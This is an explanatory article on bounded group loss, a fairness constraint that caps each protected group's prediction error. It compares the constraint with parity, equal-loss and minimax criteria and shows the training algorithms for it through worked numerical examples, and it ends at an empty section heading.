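# Bounded group loss: capping a model's prediction error for every group, with the guarantees and the cost to overall accuracy

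## What the constraint requires

Bounded group loss is a fairness constraint for models that make predictions about people. It caps a model's average error on each protected group separately, such as women and men, or every racial group in the data. The aim is to find the model with the lowest error over the whole population among those that stay under the cap for every group. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) named the constraint and gave a training algorithm and guarantees for it. The paper had two kinds of use in mind. In speech or face recognition, the constraint requires good service for every group. In lending and hiring, it guards against a score that is accurate for most applicants but badly wrong for some group of them.

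### Predictors, losses and groups

Developers train a prediction model on examples, each of which pairs known facts about a person (the features X) with the quantity to predict (the label Y). A college might hold school records (X) and first-year grade averages (Y), rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A predictor is a function f that turns features into a prediction f(X). Training searches for a good f inside a model class F that the developer fixes beforehand, such as all linear formulas or all neural networks of a certain shape. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) describes the standard method, which is to choose a loss function and take the f in F with the smallest average loss on the examples, sometimes with a penalty against overfitting.

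The loss function ℓ(Y, f(X)) measures the error of a single prediction. Squared error, (Y − f(X))², is the usual choice for quantities. A miss of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04 and a miss of 0.4 gives 0.16, so doubling the miss quadruples the loss. Log loss suits predicted probabilities of a yes-or-no outcome. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so it is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. The 0-1 error is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, so its average is the share of predictions that are wrong.

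All of these losses compare a prediction with a recorded label, which may itself be unfair. Del Barrio and colleagues warn that bias in the training data passes into the predictions. *Fair Regression* gives the example of a tool that screens job applicants and is trained with past hiring decisions as labels. A low loss then means that the tool's predictions closely match those decisions, even if the decisions were unfair.

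A protected group consists of the people who share a value a of an attribute A, such as sex or race. The group loss, E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | A = a], is the average loss over that group (E means the average and the bar means "among those with"). The overall loss is the average over everybody. *Mitigation*, a chapter in the user guide of the open-source fairness library Fairlearn, gives an example with four people that uses absolute error, the distance between prediction and label. The two people in group "a" have errors of 0 and 0.1, and the two in group "b" have errors of 0.5 each. The group losses are 0.05 and 0.5, and the overall loss is 0.275.

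### Why a low average can leave a small group badly served

In Fairlearn's case the groups are equally large. In general the overall loss is a weighted sum,

overall loss = Σ (share of group a) × (loss of group a),

with the sum running over all groups. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, point out that the same weights govern training. Most modern training moves the model's parameters step by step in the direction that lowers the average loss, and each group's pull on that direction is proportional to its share of the examples. A group with 1% of the data has 1% of the weight.

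Take an invented population of two groups. Group A makes up 80% of the people, and its labels average 0.3. Group B makes up the other 20%, and its labels average 0.7. Within each group the labels have a variance of 0.02. The model class is about as poor as a class can be: the model has no features to work with and must predict one constant c for everybody. Under squared error, the loss of a group whose labels average m is

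group loss = 0.02 + (c − m)²,

which is the spread that no constant can remove plus the squared distance from the constant to the group's mean. The overall loss is lowest when c equals the population mean, 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. At that point group A has a loss of 0.0264 and group B a loss of 0.1224, more than four times as much, while the overall loss is a comfortable-looking 0.0456. The constant ends up 0.08 away from group A's mean and 0.32 away from group B's, a ratio of one to four, which is the ratio of the group sizes turned upside down.

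A group is harmed when it is small, it follows a different pattern from the majority, and the model cannot fit both patterns at once. If both groups in this example had the same mean label, the same constant would suit both, and the minority would lose nothing by being smaller.

A speech recogniser can have a low average error rate and still do poorly for one group. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recognisers on recordings of US speakers reading the same sentences. It measured word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the best overall rate, 4.73%, but its rate was 2.79% for White speakers and 8.45% for Black speakers. Black speakers had the highest error rate under all nine models. Differences in vocabulary cannot explain the gap, since everyone read the same text,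 but the test does not establish that a small share of the training data is the cause.

Larger models may not close such gaps unaided. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) compared word error rates for standard accents and the worst-served accent on eight datasets, using 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points across the datasets, and it narrowed by a statistically significant amount over the period on only two of them. They attribute this partly to developers rarely checking for such gaps. Only 12 of the 61 benchmark evaluations in the systems' technical reports considered accent diversity at all. Poor performance on a small accent group barely changes an error rate averaged over a large mixed corpus.

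The evidence on automated grading bears more directly on the mechanism, and the effect is smaller. Wang and colleagues studied short science answers from a Californian state test. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers, and their top-scoring answers made up less than 1% of all answers. Human scorers gave English learners top scores less often than other students, and a model trained in the usual way, to minimize average loss, widened that gap by roughly 3 to 9%. The researchers used only 1% of the available training data to imitate a small test, so a model trained on more data might do better.

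*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) also gives a theoretical reason to expect the problem to grow. It uses the term "representation disparity" for a low overall loss combined with a high loss for a small group, and it models what happens when badly served users leave. In one example, similar to the one above, two groups have labels −1 and 1, and the model predicts a single constant for everyone, chosen to minimize squared error. When the groups are the same size, the best constant is 0 and both groups have the same loss. But if people stay at a rate that falls exponentially with their loss, and the developer retrains on whoever remains, this equilibrium is unstable and any small imbalance grows. The only other equilibria are constants that fit one group and not the other. This conclusion depends on the departure rate,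 which is assumed rather than observed.

Developers minimise average error partly because doing so is computationally convenient, according to Alabi, Immorlica and Kalai (2018). Their paper, *Unleashing Linear Optimizers for Group-Fair Learning and Optimization*, is the direct precursor of bounded group loss.

### The definition

A predictor f satisfies bounded group loss at level ζ (the Greek letter zeta) if

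E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | A = a] ≤ ζ for every group a.

The level ζ is the cap. Agarwal and colleagues also allow a separate cap ζ_a for each group, which gives the full optimisation problem:

minimise E[ℓ(Y, f(X))] over all f in F,
subject to E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | A = a] ≤ ζ_a for every group a.

The first line is ordinary training. The second line restricts the search to models whose loss on each group is no higher than that group's cap. Both lines use the same loss function and refer to the whole population from which the training examples come, so a model that meets the caps on its training examples may still exceed them slightly on new people.

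In the two-group example, each choice of the constant gives a pair of group losses:

| Constant c | Loss of group A | Loss of group B | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (group A's mean) | 0.0200 | 0.1800 | 0.0520 |
| 0.38 (unconstrained) | 0.0264 | 0.1224 | 0.0456 |
| 0.45 | 0.0425 | 0.0825 | 0.0505 |
| 0.50 | 0.0600 | 0.0600 | 0.0600 |
| 0.70 (group B's mean) | 0.1800 | 0.0200 | 0.1480 |

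A common cap of 0.13 changes nothing, because the unconstrained model already has both losses below it. A cap of 0.0825 does bind, because the unconstrained model's loss on group B exceeds it. Group B's loss, 0.02 + (0.7 − c)², stays within the cap only if c is within 0.25 of 0.7, so c must be at least 0.45. The overall loss rises as c moves away from 0.38, so the best permitted constant is 0.45. As the cap tightens further, the best c rises until it reaches 0.5, midway between the two means, where both groups have a loss of 0.06. Moving c in either direction from there raises one group's loss, so no constant can meet a common cap below 0.06.

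Separate caps can conflict in the same way even when each is modest. Suppose group B keeps its cap of 0.0825 and group A gets a cap of 0.03. Group A's cap requires c to be at most 0.4 and group B's requires c to be at least 0.45, so the problem has no solution.

Whether a model can meet the cap depends on the model class as well as on the cap itself. If the model in the example had a feature that revealed each person's group, it could predict 0.3 for group A and 0.7 for group B. Both losses would drop to 0.02, below the cap of 0.06. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suggest using the constraint as a diagnostic. If no model in the class meets the cap for a group, they recommend collecting more data on that group or finding more informative features for its members. In the example, only a better feature would help, because the figures already describe the entire population.

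The cap limits each group's loss but does not require the groups' losses to be equal. With two groups, a cap of 0.06 allows losses of 0.01 and 0.05, as well as 0.05 for both.

### What the definition assumes about the data

*Fair Regression* assumes that the attribute A takes a small number of distinct values, so age in years would first need sorting into bands. Labels, predictions and the loss must all lie between 0 and 1. The loss must also be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by no more than the combined change in the label and the prediction. If the label moves by 0.1 and the prediction by 0.05, the loss moves by at most 0.15.

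Some common losses need adjustment to fit. Squared error on the unit interval can change up to twice as fast as the prediction, so Agarwal and colleagues halve it. (Halving every loss and every cap in the two-group example doesn't change the solutions.) Log loss grows without limit as the predicted probability of the true outcome approaches zero, so they keep predicted probabilities between 1/(1 + e^C) and 1/(1 + e^−C), for some constant C above 1, and divide the loss by 2 log(1 + e^C). A large C allows predictions close to 0 or 1. The 0-1 error needs no adjustment when the model outputs only 0 or 1, because it then equals the absolute error.

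They also widen the search from single models to randomised predictors. A randomised predictor draws one of several models for each prediction, with fixed probabilities, and its group loss is the average of the models' group losses weighted by those probabilities. This brings no benefit in the two-group example, because squared error penalises large misses so heavily that predicting the average of several constants gives both groups a lower loss than drawing one of the constants at random. For other losses and model classes, a randomised predictor can meet a cap that no single model can.

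Computing group losses during training requires the group membership of each example, but the finished predictor does not need it. The predictor f takes only the features X as input, and the developer decides whether X includes the group attribute. Alabi and colleagues give the example of a classifier that may use gender but not race. Training it requires both attributes, but prediction requires only gender. Fairlearn likewise takes the sensitive attribute as an input when fitting the model but not when predicting. This matters where law or policy forbids a decision rule that uses race or sex. It does not help a developer who never recorded the attribute, a case Hashimoto and colleagues address with a different method.

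### Where the idea came from

Agarwal and colleagues say their fairness definitions come from earlier work, and they place bounded group loss within the general framework of Alabi and colleagues. In that framework, each of K groups, which may overlap, has its own loss. The objective to minimise can be any function of these losses that does not change too abruptly, such as the average, the largest loss, or a function that gives more weight to cutting a delivery time from two hours to one than from 48 hours to 47.

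Caps enter the framework as a penalty. In place of the overall loss, one minimises

overall loss + Γ × max(0, largest excess of any group loss over its cap),

where Γ is a large number. Provided the caps are feasible, a solution within ε of the best value of this sum has an overall loss within ε of the best that the caps permit, and it overshoots the caps by at most (ε + R)/Γ, where R is the range of possible overall losses. With losses between 0 and 1, R is at most 1, so Γ = 100 and ε = 0.01 keep the overshoot to about 0.01.

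Essentially the same constraint already existed in 2018. Agarwal and colleagues judged the earlier algorithm less efficient than their own, though still polynomial-time. They also noted that it had no statistical guarantees, meaning no bound on how far results on a sample can differ from results on the population.

*Fair and Actionable Causal Prescription Ruleset* (2025) adapts the definition to sets of rules that recommend actions. It replaces the cap on loss with a requirement that the expected gain of a randomly chosen member of the protected group exceed a threshold τ. This requirement covers only the protected group, whereas the 2019 definition caps the loss of every group, including the majority.

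## How a cap differs from equal losses, minimax and statistical parity

A cap sets a fixed limit on each group's loss. Most other group fairness criteria compare groups with each other, so a model can meet the cap and fail these criteria, or meet them and exceed the cap.

### Statistical parity

A predictor satisfies statistical parity if its predictions are independent of the protected attribute. Agarwal and colleagues, who study this criterion alongside bounded group loss, write it as

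P[f(X) ≥ z | A = a] = P[f(X) ≥ z] for every group a and every threshold z,

where P means probability. The same share of every group must get a prediction of at least 0.5, and likewise for 0.6 or any other threshold. A relaxed version lets the two sides differ by a small slack ε_a. People also invoke statistical parity in connection with the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines. Under that rule, the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group must be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

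The formula for statistical parity does not include the label Y, so it puts no limit on errors. In the two-group example, every constant satisfies parity because everyone gets the same prediction. That includes the unconstrained choice of 0.38, which predicts poorly for group B. A model with a feature that reveals each person's group can give both groups the lowest possible loss, and so meet any feasible common cap. But it violates statistical parity badly, since it predicts 0.7 for everyone in group B and 0.3 for everyone in group A.

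Statistical parity ignores the labels, which is an advantage when they are suspect. One justification for requiring equal selection rates is that recorded labels often carry gender or ethnic bias, and in some settings there is reason to expect no real difference between the groups (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, *Resource-constrained Fairness*, 2024). A cap doesn't protect against biased labels, because it measures error against them.

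### Equal losses

The equal-loss constraint requires E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | A = a] to be the same for every group. Khalili, Zhang and Abroshan (2023), in *Loss Balancing for Fair Supervised Learning*, also use a relaxed version for two groups,

|loss of group A − loss of group B| ≤ γ,

where γ is the largest gap allowed. A model with a loss of 0.5 for both groups satisfies the exact constraint, however poor a loss of 0.5 may be, and fails a cap of 0.1. A model with unequal losses below 0.1 does the reverse. Equal losses are also harder to train for, because the constraint is not convex.

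The two constraints limit each other to a degree. Losses are never negative, so a model that meets a cap of γ has a gap of at most γ. Khalili and colleagues prove a partial converse for the model with the lowest overall loss among those whose gap is at most γ. If a common cap of γ is feasible, that model's lower group loss is at most γ and its higher one at most 2γ. If both losses exceeded γ, the overall loss would too, and any model that meets the cap would have been a better choice, because its gap and overall loss are both at most γ. The lower loss is therefore at most γ, and the higher one exceeds it by at most γ.

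These guarantees are loose in practice because they use the same number for a loss and for a gap. A developer who can accept a loss of 0.2 may well find a gap of 0.2 far too wide.

### Minimax and lexicographic fairness

A minimax model makes the highest group loss as low as the model class allows. It solves

minimise over f in F: the maximum over a of E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | A = a].

*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) requires the minimax model to be Pareto efficient as well, meaning that no other model in the class is at least as good for every group and better for at least one.

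Minimax does not require the developer to choose a cap, but the worst group loss may still be unacceptable even when it is as low as the model class allows. Minimax is also harder to audit. An auditor can check a cap or equal losses from the group losses alone, but to confirm that a model is minimax, the auditor must also know what the rest of the model class could achieve. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, draw the same distinction between principles of justice that can be checked from the actual distribution, such as equality or a minimum for everyone, and principles such as maximin that require a comparison with the feasible alternatives.

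The minimax value is the lowest achievable worst-group loss, and so also the lowest feasible common cap, 0.06 in the two-group example. At that cap, only minimax models qualify, and the objective picks the one with the lowest overall loss. Looser caps select models between that one and the unconstrained model, with a higher worst-group loss but a lower overall loss. For this reason, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) introduce the capped problem as a relaxation of minimax in *Minimax Group Fairness*, and note that a small increase in the cap can sometimes greatly reduce overall loss.

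Agarwal and colleagues call bounded group loss equivalent to minimising the worst group loss while maintaining a good overall loss. The equivalence concerns the whole range of solutions, so a given cap may not produce the minimax model. In the example, a cap of 0.0825 gives the constant 0.45, as does minimising the worst group loss with the overall loss limited to 0.0505.

Minimax fixes only the highest group loss, so with more than two groups it can leave a lot undecided. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with lexicographic fairness, which selects the minimax models with the lowest second-highest loss, then the lowest third-highest loss, and so on. A cap at the minimax value instead selects the minimax model with the lowest overall loss, which favours large groups. Suppose three groups make up 10%, 10% and 80% of the population, and the class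 contains two models. Model M has group losses of 0.20, 0.18 and 0.02, and model N has 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. Both are minimax. A cap of 0.20 selects M, whose overall loss is 0.054 against 0.11 for N. Lexicographic fairness selects N, because its second-highest loss is 0.10 against 0.18 for M.

When the losses are estimates, a small error can greatly change the result of the lexicographic rule. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* illustrates this with two models whose losses on three groups are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5 + 2α, 0, 0.5), where α is tiny, and it allows random mixtures of them. With exact losses, the rule selects the first model, whose third-highest loss is 0. If an estimation error puts the minimax value at 0.5 + α, an even mixture of the two models also qualifies, with losses of 0.5 + α, 0.25 and 0.25. The rule selects this mixture because its second-highest loss is lower, and the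 third-highest loss rises from 0 to 0.25. The paper adopts a more tolerant definition of approximate fairness to avoid such changes.

### Why equal losses can leave every group worse off

Suppose a model has the same loss, L, for every group. A minimax model from the same class minimizes the highest group loss, so none of its group losses exceeds L, and it does at least as well as the equal-loss model for every group. Capping every group's loss at L gives the same guarantee. Because the equal-loss model meets this cap, the model in the class with the lowest overall loss under the cap also does at least as well overall.

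Martinez and colleagues and *Minimax Group Fairness* both state the result about minimax. *Minimax Group Fairness* adds that the best equal-loss model can be found by first finding a minimax model, then deliberately raising the error of every group whose error is below the maximum.

Requiring equal losses does no such damage in the two-group example so far, because the constant 0.5 is both the minimax and the equal-loss solution. If the variance of group B's labels is 0.20 instead of 0.02 and everything else stays the same, group B's loss becomes 0.20 + (c − 0.7)².

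| Rule | Constant c | Loss of group A | Loss of group B | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.380 | 0.0264 | 0.3024 | 0.0816 |
| Cap of 0.24 | 0.500 | 0.0600 | 0.2400 | 0.0960 |
| Cap of 0.2006 | 0.675 | 0.1606 | 0.2006 | 0.1686 |
| Minimax | 0.700 | 0.1800 | 0.2000 | 0.1840 |
| Equal loss | 0.725 | 0.2006 | 0.2006 | 0.2006 |

Group B's loss is lowest, at 0.20, when the constant equals the group's mean. This is the minimax solution, and group A's loss there is 0.18. Equalizing the losses requires raising the constant past group B's mean to 0.725, which increases both losses to 0.2006. A cap of 0.2006 gives group B that same loss but keeps the constant below group B's mean, so group A's loss is only 0.1606.

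The cause is the difference in noise, the part of the loss that no amount of data can remove. *Fairness With Minimal Harm* (2019) argues that when noise differs between groups, the gap can be eliminated only by making predictions worse for someone. Allowing a small gap can avoid this. In the variant, a limit of 0.02 or more on the gap still permits the minimax model, and a tighter limit harms both groups. A developer will not usually know that threshold in advance.

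Adding a fairness penalty to the training objective can waste accuracy in the same way. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) trained logistic regressions on three samples of employment data and found that the penalty produced models that were not Pareto efficient. That penalty was for individual fairness, which roughly means treating similar people similarly, so the result is only indirect evidence about equal losses.

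A capped optimum is always Pareto efficient. If another model had no higher loss for any group and a lower loss for at least one, it would meet the same caps with a lower overall loss, so the first model would not be the optimum.

Efficiency does not settle whether the sacrifice is reasonable, though. In the variant, minimax raises group A's loss almost sevenfold, from 0.0264 to 0.18, to bring group B's down by a third. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, object that absolute losses may not be comparable when some groups are harder to predict than others. For each group they compute

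(baseline loss − model's loss) / (baseline loss − lowest achievable loss),

where the baseline is a simple default such as predicting the mean, and they make the smallest of these ratios as large as possible.

Predicting income from age for workers in North Dakota illustrates the problem. Non-white workers had about ten times as much potential improvement as white workers. Minimax regret, which minimises the largest shortfall from a group's own best loss, gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but left white workers worse off than the baseline, at −74%. The ratio criterion gave both groups 57% of their possible improvement. A common cap also measures loss in absolute units, so the same objection applies. Developers can correct for this by hand if they set a separate cap for each group.

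### The levelling-down critique

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, make the same complaint about parity measures in general. They use "levelling down" to mean making a better-served group worse off without helping anyone else. Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts the risk of lung cancer and misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Developers can raise its recall for Black patients (the share of future cancers it catches) by moving borderline cases from low risk to high risk, but this also causes more false alarms. At some point the false alarms become unacceptable, and a gap in recall may still remain. Closing it then requires moving some white patients from high risk to low risk, so more cancers go undetected and no Black patient benefits.

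A parity constraint such as equal recall leaves the common level open, so training settles on whatever level preserves the most accuracy. This usually means lowering the better-off group's recall as well as raising the worse-off group's, because changing borderline predictions in both groups reduces accuracy less than bringing the worse-off group all the way up. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn's introductory example on the Adult income dataset under three parity constraints, and each time the gap closed partly because the better-off group's rate fell. They concede that these results do not show whether the decline was avoidable.

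Their alternative is a minimum rate constraint, which requires every group to have at least a set recall, precision or selection rate. It has the same form as a cap but replaces the loss with another measure of harm. When they gradually raised the required selection rate on the same dataset, the worse-off group's rate rose until it matched the other group's, then both rose together. Levelling up typically reduces accuracy more than a parity constraint does for the same degree of equality, which helps explain why parity methods level down.

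The term "levelling down" comes from an objection in moral philosophy to valuing equality for its own sake. If only equality mattered, it would be better for everyone to be equally badly off than for everyone to be better off by different amounts. Many egalitarians reply that they care about welfare too. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining the two by requiring equality but protecting each group with a baseline tied to how it would fare without any fairness requirement. This rules out levelling down, but it may also rule out every model. In both versions of the two-group example, no constant prediction equalises the losses without raising group A's loss above its unconstrained level.

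### The case for equality

The case for equality is strongest where groups compete for something scarce. Goethals and colleagues consider a fixed number of positive decisions, such as scholarships or specialist appointments, where the harm to a group falls as more of its members are selected. They prove that minimising the worst-off group's harm then equalises harm across groups. While harm is unequal, moving places from a better-off group to the groups with the most harm lowers the maximum, so the best allocation is one where harm is equal. This would be levelling down if the places taken from the better-off group went unused, but other people get them.

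Accuracy is often not scarce in this way. Diagnosing one patient correctly does not prevent a correct diagnosis for another. But when a score ranks applicants from every group for the same ten jobs, one group's advantage is another's disadvantage.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept some further exceptions. One is removing an entrenched advantage. US colleges have long funded prestigious men's sports far more generously than women's, and most could not afford to fund everyone at that level, so they may have to cut some of the men's funding. Another is protest, as when Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licences in support of same-sex couples until the validity of the state's marriage law was settled. They also make an exception where inequality damages people's standing as equals, by encouraging arrogance among the better off and a lack of self-respect among the worse off.

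They doubt that such reasons often apply in machine learning, where developers rarely pursue these aims or check that a parity constraint serves them. Levelling down can also be an insult in itself, as when Jackson, Mississippi, closed all its public swimming pools after being ordered to desegregate them.

A cap allows large gaps between groups' losses. In the variant example, the constants 0.5 and 0.7 both meet a cap of 0.24. At 0.5 the losses are 0.06 for group A and 0.24 for group B, four times as high. At 0.7 they are 0.18 and 0.20. The solution to the capped problem is 0.5 because its overall loss is lower, although 0.7 is better for the worse-off group. Hertweck and colleagues give a reason to object to such a gap even when every group meets the cap. They regard it as a structural injustice when a decision system's harmful mistakes fall systematically on one group.

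An equal-loss constraint is a crude way to fix this. Tightening the cap to 0.20 instead moves the constant to 0.7 and shrinks the gap from 0.18 to 0.02, and group A's extra loss at least comes with a better prediction for group B. Developers can also report the gap without constraining it. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider parity measures a useful warning that a system may be harming groups differently, but criticize using them to decide which model to deploy.

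## Training a model under the cap

Ordinary training routines minimise a single average loss and cannot limit each group's loss separately. Agarwal and colleagues address this by training a model many times on the same examples, weighting the examples differently each time. Between rounds, a group's weight rises if its loss is above the cap and falls if it is below.

### From caps to weights

The method starts from the Lagrangian, a standard device that moves constraints into the objective. Each group gets a multiplier λ_a (lambda) of zero or more, and each cap contributes one term:

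L(f, λ) = overall loss + Σ λ_a × (loss of group a − ζ_a).

Suppose f is fixed and we choose the multipliers that make L as large as possible. If some group is above its cap, its bracket is positive, and L grows without limit as λ_a grows. If every group is within its cap, no bracket is positive, so setting all multipliers to zero maximises L and leaves just the overall loss. Minimising this maximum over f therefore gives the original capped problem, because the maximum is infinite for any model that breaks a cap.

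Now suppose instead that the multipliers are fixed and we look for the best f. The caps enter L only through −Σ λ_a ζ_a, which does not depend on f and drops out. With n training examples, n_a of them in group a, the rest is

(1/n) × (sum of all losses) + Σ (λ_a / n_a) × (sum of the losses in group a).

Every example in group a appears once in each sum, so its total weight is

1/n + λ_a / n_a.

This is ordinary training on weighted examples. Multiplying each weight by n gives 1 + λ_a / (share of group a). If group B makes up 20% of the data and λ_B is 0.28, each of its examples counts 1 + 0.28/0.2 = 2.4 times as much as it would in unconstrained training. If groups overlap, as Diana and colleagues allow, an example's unscaled weight includes an extra λ_a / n_a for every group it belongs to.

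The method therefore needs only a weighted learner (called an oracle in the papers), which is a training routine that minimises a loss with non-negative weights on the examples. Many standard routines for linear regression and tree ensembles already accept such weights. The developer does not have to modify the routine to add fairness code.

The reduction is this simple because the objective and the caps use the same loss. It also keeps the training set at its original size of n examples. Statistical parity takes more work because it constrains predictions rather than losses. For that criterion, Agarwal and colleagues round the predictions to a grid of N values, and the most direct version of their algorithm then trains on n × N examples.

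### Why caps keep the problem convex

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph. Convex problems are comparatively easy to solve because any local minimum is also a global one. For a linear model with squared error or log loss, the loss on each example is a convex function of the model's coefficients. A weighted sum of convex functions is also convex if the weights are non-negative. The weights above are at least 1/n because the multiplier on an upper limit cannot be negative (a negative one would favor models that exceed the cap). So if the unconstrained problem is convex, every round of training under the cap is also convex.

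An equal-loss constraint needs a multiplier μ that can take either sign, because the gap between the groups can be too large in either direction. The Lagrangian is then

overall loss + μ × (loss of group A − loss of group B),

which puts a weight of (share of A + μ) on group A's loss and (share of B − μ) on group B's. If group B's share is 0.2 and μ is above 0.2, group B's weight is negative, and training lowers the objective by making group B's predictions worse.

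Requiring equal losses can also make the set of permitted models non-convex, so a model halfway between two permitted ones may violate the constraint. Take the original two-group example, with mean labels of 0.3 and 0.7, but let the model predict a separate constant for each group. The pairs (0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.8) both miss each group's mean by 0.1, so each group's loss is 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. The pair halfway between them, (0.3, 0.8), has losses of 0.02 and 0.03, which violates the equal-loss constraint. A cap of 0.03 permits all three pairs and every pair between them.

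In binary classification, a negative weight on an example is equivalent to a positive weight on the same example with its label flipped, because predicting 1 is wrong exactly when predicting 0 is right. Fairlearn's `grid_search.py` flips labels in this way to avoid negative weights under classification constraints. Squared error has no such equivalent, because a negative weight rewards large errors and no change of label makes a positive weight do the same.

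### The exponentiated-gradient algorithm

It remains to find the right multipliers. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game in which one player picks the model to make L small and the other picks the multipliers to make L large. A solution is a saddle point, a pair from which neither player can gain by moving alone. The inputs are the training examples, the caps (set slightly looser than the real ones, to allow for sampling error), a limit B on the sum of the multipliers and a tolerance ν (nu). The algorithm then runs as follows:

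1. Set the step size η (eta) to ν/(2B) and give every group a score θ_a (theta) of zero.
2. Convert the scores into multipliers: λ_a = B × exp(θ_a) / (1 + Σ exp(θ_b)), where the sum covers all groups b.
3. Call the weighted learner with weights 1/n + λ_a/n_a to get the round's model, f_t. This model is the best response to the current multipliers.
4. Average over the rounds so far. Q_t is the randomised predictor that draws one of f_1, …, f_t with equal probability, and λ̄_t is the mean of the multipliers.
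5. Test whether the pair (Q_t, λ̄_t) is within ν of a saddle point. If so, go to step 7.
6. Add η × (loss of group a under f_t − ζ_a) to each θ_a and return to step 2.
7. Return Q_t if every group's loss is at most ζ_a + (1 + 2ν)/B. Otherwise return "null".

Step 6 adds a group's excess loss to its score, and step 2 exponentiates the score, so the excess loss has a multiplicative effect on the group's term exp(θ_a). This is why the update is called exponentiated gradient. The 1 in the denominator acts like an extra group with no cap. When all the real groups are well within their caps, their scores fall, the 1 becomes the largest term in the denominator, and the multipliers shrink towards zero.

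All scores start at zero, so with two groups both multipliers start at B/3. If B is 100, the first model puts almost equal weight on the two groups, regardless of their sizes. In the original two-group example, where the model predicts one constant for everybody, the first constant is 0.498. The algorithm starts close to the minimax solution of 0.5 and must move from there towards the unconstrained solution.

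The limit B keeps the multipliers finite and determines how strictly training enforces the caps. For a given Q, the multipliers that maximise L put all of B on the group furthest above its cap, or are all zero if no group exceeds its cap. The model player therefore minimises the same penalised loss as in the framework of Alabi and colleagues, with B in place of Γ. If B is too small, a model that breaks a cap can have a lower penalised loss than one that meets every cap. A larger B allows only smaller violations but requires more rounds of training.

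Step 5 measures two gaps: how far L would rise if the worst possible multipliers for Q_t replaced λ̄_t, and how far L would fall if the best model for λ̄_t replaced Q_t. Computing the second gap takes a second call to the weighted learner in each round. When both gaps are at most ν, neither player can gain more than ν by switching.

The final check handles the case where no model can meet the caps. Because B limits the multipliers, the game still has a saddle point in that case, and without the check the algorithm would return a predictor that breaks the caps without any warning. With B = 100 and ν = 0.01, the tolerance in step 7 is 0.0102. In the two-group example, no constant predictor can get both losses below 0.06, so the algorithm returns null for a common cap of 0.04. A cap of 0.055 is also infeasible, but the algorithm returns a predictor with losses of about 0.06 because they exceed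 the cap by less than the tolerance. A developer should therefore still compare a returned predictor's group losses with the caps.

### Plain gradient steps

Diana and colleagues solve the same problem with a simpler update in an algorithm called MinimaxFairRelaxed. All multipliers start at zero, so the first model is the unconstrained one. After each round,

λ_a ← max(λ_a + η × (loss of group a − cap), 0).

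This is a projected gradient step. The excess loss is the gradient of L with respect to λ_a, and the max projects negative results to zero. The algorithm runs for a fixed number of rounds and returns an even mixture of all the models it has trained. It assumes that the cap is at or above the minimax value. It has no limit B or stopping test, and it never returns null. If the cap is infeasible, at least one multiplier keeps growing for as long as the algorithm runs. A developer can guard against this by first running the paper's other algorithm, MinimaxFair, which estimates the minimax value by repeatedly multiplying each group's weight by exp(η × its loss).

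The two-group example is small enough to follow by hand. With multipliers λ_A = 0 and λ_B, the groups' total weights are 0.8 and 0.2 + λ_B, and the best constant under squared error is the weighted mean of 0.3 and 0.7:

c = (0.38 + 0.7 λ_B) / (1 + λ_B).

Its distance from group B's mean works out at 0.32 / (1 + λ_B), so group B's loss is 0.02 + (0.32 / (1 + λ_B))². With a cap of 0.0825 and a fixed step size of 2, the rounds go like this:

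| Round | λ_B | Constant c | Loss of group B | Excess over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.380 | 0.1224 | 0.0399 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.1078 | 0.0253 |
| 3 | 0.130 | 0.417 | 0.1001 | 0.0176 |
| 4 | 0.166 | 0.425 | 0.0954 | 0.0129 |
| 5 | 0.191 | 0.431 | 0.0921 | 0.0096 |
| 10 | 0.253 | 0.445 | 0.0853 | 0.0028 |
| 20 | 0.277 | 0.449 | 0.0828 | 0.0003 |
| Limit | 0.280 | 0.450 | 0.0825 | 0 |

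In round 1 the excess is 0.0399, and doubling it gives the next λ_B, 0.080. The heavier weight on group B raises the constant to 0.404, which shrinks the excess and the next step. The process converges to λ_B = 0.28, where 0.32 / (1 + λ_B) = 0.25. Group A's loss stays below the cap throughout, so every step would make λ_A negative, and the projection keeps it at zero. At the solution, λ_B is also the rate at which the lowest achievable overall loss rises as group B's cap is lowered.

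Near the solution, a step size of 2 removes about a fifth of the remaining distance to the final multiplier in each round. A step size of 10 gets within 0.001 of it after three updates, but with step sizes much above 20, λ_B overshoots so far that it never settles. The developer does not know the right size in advance. In their proof, Diana and colleagues use a step size that shrinks as 1/√t, where t is the round.

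When the loss is convex in the model's parameters, a developer can also use a general convex solver instead of training repeatedly. Linear regression with squared error then becomes a problem with a quadratic objective and one quadratic constraint per group. The solver returns a single model, usually with the multipliers, and can detect when the caps are infeasible. However, it needs the loss as an explicit function of the parameters, which boosted trees and most library models don't provide, though many accept example weights.

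### Randomised and averaged predictors

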